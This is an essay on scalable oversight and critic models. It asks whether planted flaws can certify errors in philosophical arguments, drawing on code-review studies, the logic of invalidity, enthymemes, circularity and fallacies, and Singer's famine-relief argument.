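# Ground truth for flaws in philosophical arguments when the premises are disputed

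## Planted flaws, critic models and the contrast with code

A critic model is an AI system that points out flaws in a text, such as a computer program, a diagnosis, a legal opinion or a philosophical essay. Its output is a critique, which states one or more objections. Developers want critic models because AI systems now produce more work than people can check, some of it hard enough that specialists miss the mistakes. Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise such work.

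To train or evaluate a critic model, researchers need to know which objections are right. Collecting natural flaws and getting experts to agree on them is slow, so researchers often plant flaws instead. A person or another AI system deliberately puts a flaw into a text and records what it is and where it is. Researchers then use this record as ground truth and judge critiques against it.

The method works well for computer code. It would be useful in philosophy because a language model can write a fluent case for almost any position in ethics or metaphysics, and a reader may find the case convincing even though one of its steps fails. Training does not reliably prevent this. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes how training for debate, where two AI systems argue before a judge, may favour whichever answer is easier to defend when the accurate answer rests on patterns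 that a model cannot put into words. A critic could help the reader by finding the failing step, but if it had only learned to object to unpopular premises, its equally fluent objections would mislead them.

### Arguments and how they fail

An argument offers some statements, the premises, in support of another, the conclusion. For example, the library closes at six on Sundays, and today is Sunday, so the library closes at six today. This argument is valid, which means that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. If the library actually closes at five on Sundays, the argument is still valid, but it has a premise flaw, a defect in what it assumes. A sound argument is valid and has true premises.

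The same argument can be rearranged to say that the library closes at six on Sundays and it closes at six today, so today is Sunday. If the library also closes at six on Tuesdays, both premises can be true on a Tuesday, when the conclusion is false. This is an inferential flaw, a defect in the step from premises to conclusion. Finding it only takes thinking of a counterexample like Tuesday, whereas finding a wrong closing time requires checking the notice on the library door.

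### Planting bugs in code

The best-known study of planted flaws is OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4, to review Python code that ChatGPT had written. They paid contractors to plant flaws in the code, a process they called tampering. The contractors came from the pool that OpenAI used for training ChatGPT, and those who reviewed code reported a median of five years' experience with Python.

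1. A contractor edited a model-written answer so that it contained a subtle bug.
2. The contractor wrote an explanation of the bug, as if they had caught it in an ordinary code review.
3. The contractor ran an existing critic on the altered code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not enforce this strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.
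4. The same contractor then compared four critiques of the code, three by models and one put together from the contractor's own explanation. For each critique they rated from 1 to 7 whether it pointed out the planted bug, whether it missed other severe problems, whether it contained nitpicks or invented problems, and how good it was overall.
5. OpenAI trained a second model to predict the overall ratings, and then trained the critic to write critiques that this second model scored highly.

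McAleese and colleagues planted bugs even though ChatGPT made plenty of mistakes of its own. They feared that raters working with ordinary answers would reward style, struggle to verify obscure objections, and miss what a critique had left out. Many ordinary answers also contain no severe mistake. A planted bug gives the rater something definite to look for.

Both CriticGPT and plain ChatGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors who spent a median of about fifty minutes reviewing each example. On code with natural errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The models also reported more nonexistent bugs than people did. The planted bugs were on average more severe and harder for people to spot than natural ones, which affects what a critic learns from them.

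The agreement data bear most directly on philosophy. McAleese and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how closely independent raters agreed in their labels. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Raters agreed significantly more on whether a critique had included the reference bug than on whether it was comprehensive, contained a nitpick or made up a problem. When they had to choose the better of two critiques overall, they often disagreed, especially on ordinary low-rated answers that came with no description of a bug. They agreed significantly more on this choice when the code had a planted bug and came with a description of it.

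McAleese and colleagues attribute this agreement to the more objective nature of the question about the bug, which seems partly right. But some of the agreement must come from the description. Both raters read the same description and check whether a critique mentions the same thing, so they are doing a matching task and could agree perfectly even if the description were wrong. High agreement therefore shows that the label is easy to apply, but whether the label is true has to be checked separately. In code that check is easy, since anyone who doubts the contractor can run the program.

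CriticGPT was a research model. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes what OpenAI built afterwards, a reviewer that can search a whole codebase and execute the code. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. Within OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. To measure how its performance varied with computing power, Trębacz and colleagues tested it on issues that people had already confirmed. Even for code, this test could not establish whether a new issue raised by the reviewer was real, so a person had to check.

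### Medicine, law and science

*FindTheFlaws* extends the idea to fields where no program can be run. Its five datasets contain long worked answers, some correct and some flawed, with expert notes on the errors. Recchia and colleagues planted flaws only in the mathematics, science and programming material. For mathematics and related subjects, GPT-4 corrupted worked solutions and the researchers checked and revised the results, which left 95 questions. For 191 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions and specialists, most of them with doctorates, rewrote the drafts where they could make the errors subtler. The specialists were told to leave one clear first error that other experts would locate at the same step.

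In medicine and law, experts marked flaws that models had made in their own answers, rather than flaws someone had planted. For 319 medical examination questions, two clinicians each chose an answer and assessed GPT-4's reasoning, spending a median of 29 minutes per question. Recchia and colleagues excluded from the scoring the 97 questions for which neither clinician arrived at the official answer. Another dataset has 452 short arguments about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. At least two specialists reviewed every sentence of every argument (three attorneys in each field of law).

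In the conference version, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) added newer models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, both from 2025. The table compares the best model's score on each task with a human expert baseline. "Spotting" means telling correct items from flawed ones. It is scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed flaws and false alarms. "Explaining" is the share of flawed items for which the account of the error matched the one on record, as judged by another AI model.

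| Material | Spotting: model | Spotting: expert | Explaining: model | Explaining: expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical examination answers | 0.937 | 0.548 | 0.804 | 0.344 |
| Surgery, sentence by sentence | 0.936 | 0.940 | 0.819 | 0.846 |
| Law, sentence by sentence | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.819 | 0.587 |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.970 | 0.890 | 0.768 | 0.596 |
| The same, right verdict but faulty reasoning | – | – | 0.401 | 0.264 |

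The expert figures are conservative. The figure for medical examinations comes from a single clinician, while the surgery figure is a majority vote of three. Still, the 2025 models had matched or passed individual experts on much of this material.

The last row is the most relevant to philosophy. In these items, an argument reaches the right verdict on a program through bad reasoning, so a critic can't detect the flaw from the verdict. The best model matched the recorded error in 40% of cases, and the human baseline did so in 26%. Recchia and colleagues suspect that some of these items are inherently ambiguous, since skilled programmers agreed so little about them. Tests can show that a program fails, but not which sentence in a paragraph about the program contains the mistake. Critics of philosophical prose also have to find mistakes in paragraphs, so they face the same difficulty.

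Expert disagreement also affected which sentences were used to score models. In law, 103 of 522 sentences drew an objection from only one of the three attorneys. In surgery, the two reviewers disagreed about 479 of 2,383. Recchia and colleagues labelled these sentences ambiguous and excluded them from scoring, which removed about a fifth of the material in each field. This is a sensible precaution for a medical test, but a philosophical dataset made by the same rule would lose the premises that philosophers argue about.

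Scientific papers are an intermediate case. For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had AI models insert errors into papers accepted at a leading machine-learning conference, each error meant to invalidate one of the paper's main claims. This produced 713 paper-error pairs. GPT-5, the best of five models, located the planted error in 39.1% of cases when it could offer ten candidate passages. Xi and colleagues chose peer-reviewed papers partly to lower the risk that a critic would lose credit for finding a genuine mistake, though peer review doesn't remove that risk. In *CLAIMCHECK* (2025), AI researchers judged whether real reviewers' objections were valid, with no planted error to compare them to. Their agreement was low, with an alpha of 18.2 on a scale where 100 is perfect.

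### What certifies a bug, and what would certify a false premise

The contractors in the CriticGPT study vouched for their own bugs. Later work on code has automated that check. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, train one model both to plant bugs in real software and to repair them. A planted bug counts only if some minimum number of tests that passed on the original code fail on the altered code. The system also restores each altered file by itself. If restoring a file does not make at least one failing test pass, that file was not part of the bug, and the system rejects the whole item.

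Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-growth*, use a similar rule and write it as a product:

Q = E × V × T

Each factor is 1 or 0. E is 1 if the clean program runs and passes the target tests, V is 1 if the alteration applies properly and stays within the editing limits, and T is 1 if the target tests then fail. The system keeps the bug only if Q is 1 and the other designated tests still pass.

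This kind of certificate depends on the original program being correct, and the test itself can be badly written. A test's authority comes from a specification, a statement of what the program is supposed to do. But people are entitled to decide what the specification is. If a customer wants invoices sorted with the newest first, a program that puts the oldest first is wrong, and we can establish that without a theory of how invoices should be sorted. Anyone can rerun the test and get the same result, whatever they think of the person who planted the bug.

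Compare a short argument about free will. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens.

1. A person is morally responsible for an act only if she could have done otherwise.
2. If determinism is true, no one could ever have done otherwise.
3. So if determinism is true, no one is morally responsible for any act.

The argument is valid, but competent philosophers reject each of its premises. Some challenge premise 1 with the case of a woman who does something willingly, unaware that a device in her brain would have forced her to do it if she had wavered. They say she is responsible even though she could not have done otherwise. Others challenge premise 2 by holding that "she could have done otherwise" only means that she would have if she had chosen to, which may be true even in a deterministic world. Defenders of the argument have replies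 to both challenges. Premises 1 and 2 are disputed, meaning that experts disagree about them after considering the arguments.

Suppose a tamperer takes an essay which holds that responsibility does not require the ability to do otherwise, replaces that claim with premise 1, and records premise 1 as the planted flaw. A critic that attacks premise 1 scores a hit, and one that attacks premise 2 scores a miss or a false alarm. Yet a philosopher who accepts premise 1 would say that the tamperer had repaired the essay. The record proves that someone changed the sentence, but not that the change made it false, and there was no earlier version that everyone accepted as correct.

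The closest thing here to a failing test in code seems to be the case of the woman with the device, which is designed to show that premise 1 is false. But the case shows this only if one judges that she is responsible, and philosophers who accept premise 1 may dispute that judgment or the description of the case. The essay's author cannot settle the matter by stipulating what "responsible" means, because readers may fairly ask whether responsibility in that sense is what they care about when they blame someone.

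Using an AI model as the judge does not remove the difficulty. In *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026), language models proposed counterexamples to definitions of 20 concepts, and human experts and a model judged whether they worked. Agreement on individual items was moderate, among the humans and between the humans and the model, but the model accepted roughly twice as many counterexamples as the humans. A critic scored by that judge would get credit for many objections that the experts rejected. The other obvious option is to have experts rate whole critiques, as in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), but this method does not use planted flaws.

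It is easier to plant a checkable flaw in the step from premises to conclusion. Suppose the tamperer leaves both premises alone and changes line 3 to "So no one is morally responsible for any act." The new conclusion follows only if determinism is true, and neither premise includes that claim. A philosopher can see the gap without first deciding what responsibility requires.

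## When an inference can be shown to be invalid

Logicians have exact methods for showing that a step fails, as it does in the altered free will argument, but these methods work on arguments in a formal language. Philosophers write in prose, so anyone who certifies a flaw in an inference must also show that the formal version matches the author's argument.

### Countermodels

Consider the step from "everyone has some cause" to "some one cause is everyone's". In logical notation ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is at least one", and Cyx means that y causes x. The argument is then:

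∀x ∃y Cyx, so ∃y ∀x Cyx

If the premise is true, each thing has a cause, but the causes may differ. The conclusion requires a single cause for all of them. Logicians call this inference a quantifier shift because it swaps the order of "for every" and "there is".

The form can be proved invalid with a countermodel, an imaginary world in which the premise is true and the conclusion false. SoftOption's *Exercise 3 — Two quantifiers* (2026), a logic exercise, has one with three things, where a causes c, c causes b, and b causes a. Each thing has a cause, so the premise is true. But each causes only one thing, so nothing causes all three and the conclusion is false.

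Checking this doesn't require a view about causation, because C could just as well mean "sits immediately to the left of" at a round table for three. A valid form never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, whatever its letters mean, so one countermodel is enough to show that a form is invalid.

It is harder to show that a particular philosopher made this mistake. Feser (2011) discusses a logic textbook in which Harry Gensler accuses Aristotle, Aquinas and Locke of it. According to Gensler, Aquinas argued that if each thing fails to exist at some time, there must be a time when nothing exists. That step is a quantifier shift. But a defender can reply that Aquinas also assumed that every possibility comes about given endless time, including the possibility that nothing exists. The argument would then rely on a claim about time and possibility, and the countermodel would no longer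 show that it is invalid.

### Why an invalid form proves so little

Gerald Massey generalized this difficulty in *The Fallacy behind Fallacies* (1981), holding that logicians can prove an argument valid by its form but cannot prove one invalid in the same way.

An argument has many forms, depending on how much detail one writes down. "Sam and Sue are doctors, so Sue is a doctor" has the form "p and q, so q". That form is valid, so the argument is valid. If a single letter stands for the whole premise, the same argument has the form "p, so q", which is invalid because p could be true and q false. Every argument with one premise has that form, however good it is. To prove an argument invalid by its form, one would have to show that it has no valid form.

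Logicians cannot show that an inference is invalid by checking it against a list of valid forms, because they keep finding new ones. Finocchiaro's *Informal factors in the formal evaluation of arguments* repeats Massey's example "John took a walk by the river, so John took a walk". Nobody doubts this inference, but logicians had no valid form for it until the philosopher Donald Davidson devised one in the 1960s. Davidson read such sentences as describing events, so the premise means that there was a walk, John took it, and it was by the river. The conclusion leaves out only the river. A labeller who relied on the older list would have marked this valid argument as flawed.

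Even a named fallacy can have valid instances. Affirming the consequent is the pattern "if p then q; q; so p". Massey's example fits it:

1. If God created something, God created everything.
2. God created everything.
3. So God created something.

As long as anything exists, line 3 follows from line 2 alone. García, in *Are there valid instances of the fallacy of affirmation of the consequent?*, calls this a trick, since line 1 is unnecessary and the argument is therefore not a genuine case of the fallacy. That may be right, but we can tell that line 1 is unnecessary only by considering what the sentences mean as well as their pattern. A labeller who matched texts to patterns would still have recorded a flaw in a valid step.

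Massey accepted one way to prove an argument invalid, which is to show that its premises are true and its conclusion is false. This rarely helps in philosophy, where experts disagree about whether the premises and conclusions are true.

Krabbe, in *Can we ever pin one down to a formal fallacy?*, replies that an imagined situation will do as well as the actual one. Take another of Massey's examples:

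1. If Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, Pittsburgh is not.
2. Pittsburgh is not the capital of Pennsylvania.
3. So Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania.

Harrisburg is the capital, so Massey's method does not apply. But if Philadelphia were the capital instead, both premises would be true and the conclusion would be false, so the argument is invalid.

Unlike a countermodel, this method keeps the meanings of the words. Krabbe illustrates the difference with the argument "If it doesn't rain, my parents are coming; it doesn't rain; so my father is coming." If each simple sentence gets its own letter, the form has a countermodel in which "my parents are coming" is true and "my father is coming" is false. But given what the words mean, both parents can't come without the father, so the argument is valid even though its form is not.

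In philosophy, restoring the meanings can bring back disputes. The three-thing countermodel becomes a causal loop in which each thing indirectly causes itself, and some philosophers deny that this is possible. Similarly, a counterexample to the argument "this creature is an exact physical copy of a conscious person, so it is conscious" would be an exact copy that is not conscious, and philosophers of mind have long disagreed about whether there could be one. Krabbe grants that what people count as possible depends on the context and changes over the history of ideas.

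Other critics of Massey defend the use of forms. Finocchiaro adopts Thomas McKay's proposal that an invalid form counts against an argument if the form "represents all details likely to be relevant to the validity of the argument". The form "p, so q" fails this test because it leaves out nearly everything. Whether a richer form passes is a matter of judgment, and later analysis may overturn that judgment. Botting similarly holds in *A good argument that bad arguments are bad* that an invalid form can be a good reason to call an argument invalid without being a deductive proof.

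Bowles (1999), in *The Asymmetry Thesis and the Diversity of "Invalid" Argument-Forms*, gives forms that make ordinary arguments invalid. One is "most xs are ys, so this x is a y", where the premise makes the conclusion only probable. There are odd exceptions, such as when the premise contradicts itself, and Bowles does not know how many kinds there are. Still, the form looks useful to a tamperer if the argument's author presents the conclusion as certain. If she meant only that this x is probably a y, she has made no mistake. Krabbe would let her answer the charge of invalidity this way, though she may then have to add "probably" to her conclusion.

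I think these replies show that Massey's thesis is too strong. Logicians can often give excellent grounds for calling an argument invalid, but those grounds always concern one reading of what the author wrote.

### Unstated premises

Authors often leave out premises, and an argument with an unstated premise is called an enthymeme. Krabbe gives the example "it's raining, so we won't go out". The step is invalid as stated, since people can go out in the rain, but a listener naturally supplies the premise that we don't go out when it rains.

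The trouble is that one can make any argument valid, however bad the original step was, by adding a conditional of the form "if the premises are true, the conclusion is true", as Jacquette points out in *Charity and the Reiteration Problem for Enthymemes*.

The premises of the altered free will argument are that moral responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise and that determinism would remove that ability. Line 3, that no one is morally responsible for any act, does not follow without the further premise that determinism is true.

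But an author who argues like this very likely believes in determinism and left it unstated. If we add "determinism is true" as a premise, line 3 follows. Any defect must then be in the premises, and the added one is disputed.

Suppose the planted flaw is recorded as "line 3 does not follow", and three critic models read the essay. One objects that the conclusion needs the condition "if determinism is true". Another objects that the author has assumed determinism without arguing for it. Both identify the same gap, so both should get credit, even though the second describes a premise flaw. The third argues that determinism is false because some quantum events are random. This objection targets a sentence that isn't in the essay, and a philosopher who believes in determinism will reject it. It is unclear whether this critic has found the planted flaw.

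Arguments throughout ethics can be redescribed in the same way. *Implicit premises*, a teaching text, gives the example of the argument that schools should have a more comprehensive literacy programme because some people leave school unable to read. This step is invalid, because a fact alone does not entail that anyone should do anything. The argument becomes valid if we add the premise that if some people leave school unable to read, schools should have such a programme. People who disagreed about the step will now disagree about this premise.

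Some theorists make this a general policy. Xie (2020) describes reconstructive deductivism, the view that all informal arguments are best read as attempts at valid ones. The analyst adds whatever premise makes the argument valid, then evaluates only the premises. On this view, a tamperer who tries to plant an inferential flaw in ordinary prose plants an unstated premise instead.

Others restrict what the analyst may add. Jacquette prefers a premise with content of its own to a conditional that merely repeats the argument, but allows the conditional because some arguments need one. Paglieri and Woods (2010), in *Enthymemes*, give more weight to parsimony and less to charity, the practice of reading an argument in its best form. Trudy Govier's *The Problem of Missing Premises* adds that analysts can dispute whether anything is missing at all. A flaw label therefore depends on a policy for filling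 gaps, and experts have not agreed on one.

### Begging the question

An argument can be sound and still be useless. "The library closes at six, so the library closes at six" is valid, and it is sound if the library does close at six, but it doesn't help anyone who was unsure. An argument begs the question if it assumes what it is supposed to establish. A countermodel can't reveal this flaw in a valid argument, because valid arguments have no countermodels.

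Circularity is easy to certify when the conclusion appears word for word among the premises. Usually the wording differs, and then theorists disagree about what makes the argument circular. *Two Accounts of Begging the Question* (Ritola 2009) compares two answers. On John Biro's objective account, an argument begs the question if nobody could justifiably believe one of its premises without first justifiably believing the conclusion. On the subjective account, which David Sanford proposed and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong developed in 1999, an argument begs the question if the arguer's belief in a premise actually depends on her belief in the conclusion or on her reasons for it.

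The two accounts give different results for the argument "Jones is a man who has never married, so Jones is a bachelor". Suppose Ann guesses from Jones's appearance that he is a bachelor and infers that he has never married. Later she forgets how she reached that second belief and offers it as proof that he is a bachelor. Ben gives the same argument after reading the municipal register. Only Ann has argued in a circle, although both used the same words.

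Ritola thinks the objective account is still needed. Suppose we know that we live either in a world where God makes our perceptions trustworthy or in one where a demon makes them untrustworthy. Someone argues, "I clearly and distinctly perceive that there is a God, so there is a God". We could trust that perception only if we already knew which world we were in. Two philosophers who believe neither the premise nor the conclusion can see that the argument is circular, so the circularity cannot be in their beliefs. Ritola concludes that both accounts describe something real.

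The reader's beliefs may matter as well. In *Begging the Question*, Sanford observes that people usually accuse an argument of begging the question with a particular audience in mind. Ebert, in *Question-Begging Arguments as Ones That Do Not Extend Knowledge*, tries to avoid relying on a particular audience by asking whether an argument could add to the knowledge of an idealized competent knower. This gives everyone the same test, but to apply it they must agree on what such a knower could know without already knowing the conclusion.

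A planted text normally comes with no record of its author's beliefs and no named audience, so there is often no way to settle whether it begs the question. In the free will debate, for example, some philosophers say that the best-known argument that determinism removes the ability to do otherwise begs the question against those who think that people in a deterministic world still have it. Others deny this. A tamperer who recorded the argument as circular would be taking a side in the dispute.

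### A disputed rule of inference

Some experts disagree even about modus ponens, the rule that "if p then q" and "p" together give "q", though until now it has been safe to assume that experts agree on which forms are valid. *A Counterexample to Modus Ponens* (McGee 1985) uses the American presidential election of 1980, when polls had the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third.

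1. If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
2. A Republican will win.
3. So if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.

Someone who had seen the polls had good reason to believe line 1, since Reagan and Anderson were the only Republicans in the race. She also had good reason to believe line 2, since Reagan was far ahead. But she had no reason to believe line 3, because if Reagan lost, the winner would almost certainly be Carter.

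McGee attributes the counterexample to the conditional inside a conditional. In English we seem free to move from "if p and q, then r" to "if p, then if q, then r", a principle called exportation. McGee proved that, given some standard assumptions, exportation and modus ponens can both hold without exception only when "if" means the material conditional, which makes "if p then q" true whenever p is false or q is true. On that reading, line 3 is true because Reagan won, so the argument is no longer a counterexample. McGee answers that people do not use "if" this way. Those who expected Reagan to win did not conclude that Anderson would win if Reagan didn't.

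Many philosophers have tried to save modus ponens. Mandelkern (2020), in *A counterexample to modus ponenses*, describes a common reply, which distinguishes truth from full acceptance. If someone fully accepts that a Republican will win, and so rules out Carter, she should also accept that Anderson will win if Reagan doesn't. The person who read the polls only thought line 2 very likely. Modus ponens may therefore still be safe for premises that one fully accepts. Mandelkern argues that this defence fails for subjunctive conditionals, which concern what would have happened. Rubin, in *A Note on McGee's Counterexample to Modus Ponens*, instead objects that asserting line 2 is inappropriate in the circumstances.

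A tamperer planting flaws can avoid this dispute by using only simple conditionals, those with no other conditional inside them. McGee sees every reason to keep modus ponens for these.

### Informal fallacies

Textbooks also list informal fallacies, supposedly bad patterns of reasoning that depend more on content than on logical form. For example, an ad hominem argument attacks the person instead of the claim, and a post hoc argument concludes that one event caused another because it came first. These lists seem to provide ready-made flaws to plant in arguments.

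Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015), in *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious*, argue that definitions of fallacies don't give us a useful way to identify bad arguments, because of a dilemma they call the Fallacy Fork. If we define a fallacy strictly, so that the arguer must claim that her conclusion follows with certainty, it is plainly a mistake, but hardly anyone makes it. If we loosen the definition to fit what people actually say, many of the arguments it covers are reasonable, and we can't tell which from the pattern.

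For example, a man takes a homeopathic pill for a cold, feels better three days later, and credits the pill. A woman eats a mushroom, feels sick a few hours later, and blames the mushroom. Both infer a cause from the order of events, and it takes background knowledge to tell the two cases apart. The woman's suspicion is sensible because mushrooms can contain toxins, while the pill is too diluted to have a chemical effect.

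Boudry and colleagues also discuss a case from the philosophy of religion. Some atheists argue that psychology and evolution can explain religious belief without God, and that this weakens the case for God. Some theists answer that judging a belief by its origin is a fallacy, known as the "genetic fallacy". Boudry and colleagues side with the atheists, because an explanation of religious belief that doesn't involve God competes with one that does. Whether or not they are right, a tamperer who marked the atheists' argument as a genetic fallacy would be relying on a label that philosophers dispute.

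Boudry and colleagues support their claim with chosen examples rather than a count of real arguments, so they do not establish how rare clear fallacies are. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog, quotes Boudry recalling that he looked for clear fallacies in real life and mostly found none, but this is only an anecdote.

Fallacy theory also has defenders. Govier's *Formalism and Informalism in Theories of Reasoning and Argument* holds that informal fallacies are fairly common mistakes which no formal rule usefully describes, and that spotting them takes knowledge of the subject. Steven Novella, writing in 2017 for the sceptics' organisation The NESS, agrees that the Fallacy Fork exists but disagrees that people who criticize bad arguments should give up the concept of a fallacy. This is a reasonable defence of teaching fallacies, but it does not help much with certifying them, because neither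 Govier nor Novella claims that an argument's pattern alone settles whether it is bad.

A tamperer faces the same dilemma. She can write "he earns money from this theory, so it is certainly false", which is clearly wrong but unlike anything a careful philosopher would publish. Or she can write "he earns money from this theory, so we should check his evidence with extra care", which is realistic but contains no mistake. Informed readers may disagree about many cases between these two, so researchers have to measure how often they agree.

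### When an inferential flaw is certifiable

Krabbe concludes that a critic may be able to show that an arguer has committed a formal fallacy, "but only if she lets us". The arguer has to accept the formal version of her argument as fair and stop offering other readings. Someone writing an ordinary essay never has to do either, but a tamperer controls the text and can write both concessions into it.

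An inference can be shown to be invalid only if the text settles how to formalize it. The premises and conclusion should be explicit, each important word should keep one meaning, the conditionals should be simple, and the author should present the conclusion as following with certainty. The text must also rule out any missing premise that a fair reader would otherwise add.

Two extra sentences in the free will essay would do this. In the first, the author would say that she takes no position on whether determinism is true, and in the second, that her conclusion follows from her two premises alone. A reader then couldn't add "determinism is true" as a premise without contradicting the first sentence. The second sentence rules out any further premise, including "if the premises are true, no one is responsible".

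A countermodel then shows that the inference is invalid. In a world with one person who performs one act, let D mean that determinism is true, A that she could have done otherwise, and R that she is morally responsible. The premises become "if R then A" and "if D then not A", and the conclusion becomes "not R". If D is false while A and R are true, both premises are true and the conclusion is false, which a program can check.

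A philosopher who thinks that moral responsibility is impossible in any world will say that the world just described could not exist. She accepts the conclusion because of a further argument about responsibility, which the essay's author has claimed not to need, so she can agree that the step fails as written. Published essays seldom contain such explicit disclaimers, so an author can usually repair a step that looks invalid by adding a premise she already believes.

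## What a planted flaw can mean when a premise is disputed

By adding a few sentences, a tamperer can stop readers from repairing a broken step. This does not work for a disputed premise. She can still alter the text and record a flaw, but "flaw" could then mean at least five things:

1. The planted premise is false.
2. The text departs from an original that the researcher takes to be good.
3. The text fails by its own commitments. It may contradict itself, misreport a theory or contain a step that does not follow.
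4. The argument fails for a particular audience, for example by assuming something that neutral readers would not grant.
5. A panel of experts agrees on the label, at a threshold that the researcher fixed in advance.

This is a working division, not a standard one, and one edit can be a flaw in several of these senses. For each sense, anyone who scores critics needs to know whether someone must settle the premise before applying the label, whether philosophers on the other side would accept the label, and whether a critic could find the flaw from the text alone.

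### Singer's argument for famine relief

Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, argued that people in rich countries have a duty to give away much of what they spend on themselves. He wrote when millions of refugees from East Bengal were short of food and shelter. If I walk past a shallow pond where a child is drowning, I ought to wade in, even though my clothes will get muddy. Singer held that the same principle covers a refugee ten thousand miles away, even when millions of other people could help and do not.

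He stated the principle in a strong and a moderate version. With the moderate one, part of his argument runs as follows:

1. Death from lack of food, shelter or medical care is very bad.
2. If an act would prevent something very bad and sacrifice nothing morally significant, we ought to do it.
3. Giving famine relief the money we spend on looking fashionable would prevent such deaths and sacrifice nothing morally significant.
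4. So we ought to give famine relief the money we spend on looking fashionable.

The argument is valid. Singer called the moderate principle "surely undeniable", but in a later postscript he conceded to the philosopher John Arthur that someone could think dressing fashionably is morally significant "without being obviously irrational". Line 3 is therefore open to dispute. Arthur also held that we may give our own interests extra weight simply because they are ours. Singer rejected this as contrary to the impartiality that moral judgments require.

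### A false premise

Suppose the tamperer agrees with Arthur about our own interests. She replaces line 2 with Singer's strong principle and records the new line as false:

> 2. If an act would prevent something bad and sacrifice nothing of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.

The conclusion still follows, since anything very bad is bad, and an act that sacrifices nothing significant sacrifices nothing comparable. But as in the free will essay, the label is correct only if the new premise is false. Singer would reject the label, since he thought the strong version was correct and used the moderate version only to show how much follows from a weaker assumption.

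A critic with only the text could usefully point out that the new line 2 is stronger than the conclusion requires, but that would not show that the line is false.

Falsity is a workable standard for identifying flaws in premises that nobody disputes. Singer reports that Britain had given £14.75 million to the refugees, while its share of the development costs of Concorde, a supersonic airliner, already exceeded £275 million. If a tamperer swapped the two figures, Singer and Arthur would both agree that the altered premise was flawed. A critic would have to know the figures or look them up to catch the swap, so catching it would be little evidence of how well the critic judges moral principles.

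### A departure from a good original

This time the tamperer changes lines 2 and 4:

> 2. If an act would prevent something very bad and sacrifice nothing morally significant, it would be good to do it but not wrong to leave it undone.
>
> 4. So it would be good to give famine relief the money we spend on looking fashionable, but not wrong to keep it.

This argument is valid too. Comparing the two texts is enough to confirm that it differs from Singer's, and Singer and Arthur would agree that it does. They might not agree that the change is a defect. Singer wrote his paper partly to attack the ordinary view that giving to the poor is admirable but optional. People who hold that view will find the altered argument more convincing than the original.

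Singer cannot decide what counts as correct the way a customer who orders a program can, so a departure from his paper is not automatically a mistake. Singer himself later judged the moderate principle too weak, in the postscript, because it makes the duty to give too easy to avoid. A researcher who takes the 1972 argument as the standard would therefore be defending a premise he no longer thought adequate.

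Nothing in the altered text reveals the change, so a critic could find it only by remembering Singer's paper. Finding it would therefore test the critic's memory rather than its judgment.

### A failure by the text's own commitments

Suppose an essay on famine relief follows Singer in holding that distance makes no moral difference. The tamperer adds a sentence a page later:

> Because the refugees are so far away, our duty to them is weaker than our duty to the child in the pond.

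A reader can see from the text alone that the essay contradicts itself, without deciding whether distance matters, so philosophers on both sides would accept the label. The record should describe the contradiction rather than name the added sentence as the mistake, because a critic who thinks distance matters has found the same flaw even if it recommends deleting the earlier claim instead.

A misreported theory works in a similar way. The tamperer could write:

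> Singer regards giving to famine relief as generous, but not as a duty.

Singer explicitly says the opposite. A critic can confirm this without deciding whether he is right, but needs his paper or an essay that quotes enough of it. Scholars also disagree about what philosophers meant, so only clear misreports can safely be labeled as flaws.

For a broken step, Singer supplies an example himself. He considers an argument that someone might use to justify giving very little:

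1. If everyone in my position gave £5, there would be enough for the refugees.
2. I have no reason to give more than other people in my position.
3. So I have no obligation to give more than £5.

Singer accepts both premises and grants that the argument looks sound. He objects that it supports only the conclusion that I would have no obligation to give more than £5 if everyone gave £5. Most people will not give it. A tamperer could start with this conditional conclusion and delete the "if" clause, as in the altered free will argument.

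However, Singer's diagnosis depends on how one reads line 2. If it means that my obligation is no greater than other people's, Singer can accept it, but line 3 does not follow, because we may all be obliged to give much more than £5. Line 2 may instead mean that I need not give more than other people actually give. If they give £5 or less, line 3 does follow. The problem is then line 2 itself, which would excuse someone who leaves the child in the pond because other bystanders are doing nothing.

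The tamperer should therefore write "my obligation is no greater than theirs". As in the free will essay, the tamperer should also rule out further premises, such as the claim that nobody ever has to do more than a fair share.

### A failure for an audience

The tamperer now replaces lines 2 and 3 of Singer's argument with a single premise:

> People who spend money on looking fashionable are failing in a duty to give it to famine relief.

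Singer believes this, so he would not call it false. But he and Arthur could both agree that it gives an undecided reader no reason to accept the conclusion, since it already contains the conclusion. Nobody has to settle whether there is such a duty, and a critic can find the flaw from the text if told who the intended readers are.

In *The Problem of Evil*, the philosopher Peter van Inwagen (2005) describes a neutral audience in detail. He imagines an atheist and a theist debating before agnostics. Everyone is highly intelligent, rational and well informed, and never tires. The agnostics want to know whether God exists but have no preference about the answer. Each debater therefore considers whether the agnostics, rather than the opponent, will accept a premise.

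Van Inwagen made this a general test in a 2006 book. By his definition, which Hu quotes in *Must a Successful Argument Convert an Ideal Audience?*, an argument for a claim succeeds if someone could use it, under ideal circumstances, to convert ideal agnostics to that claim in the presence of an ideal opponent.

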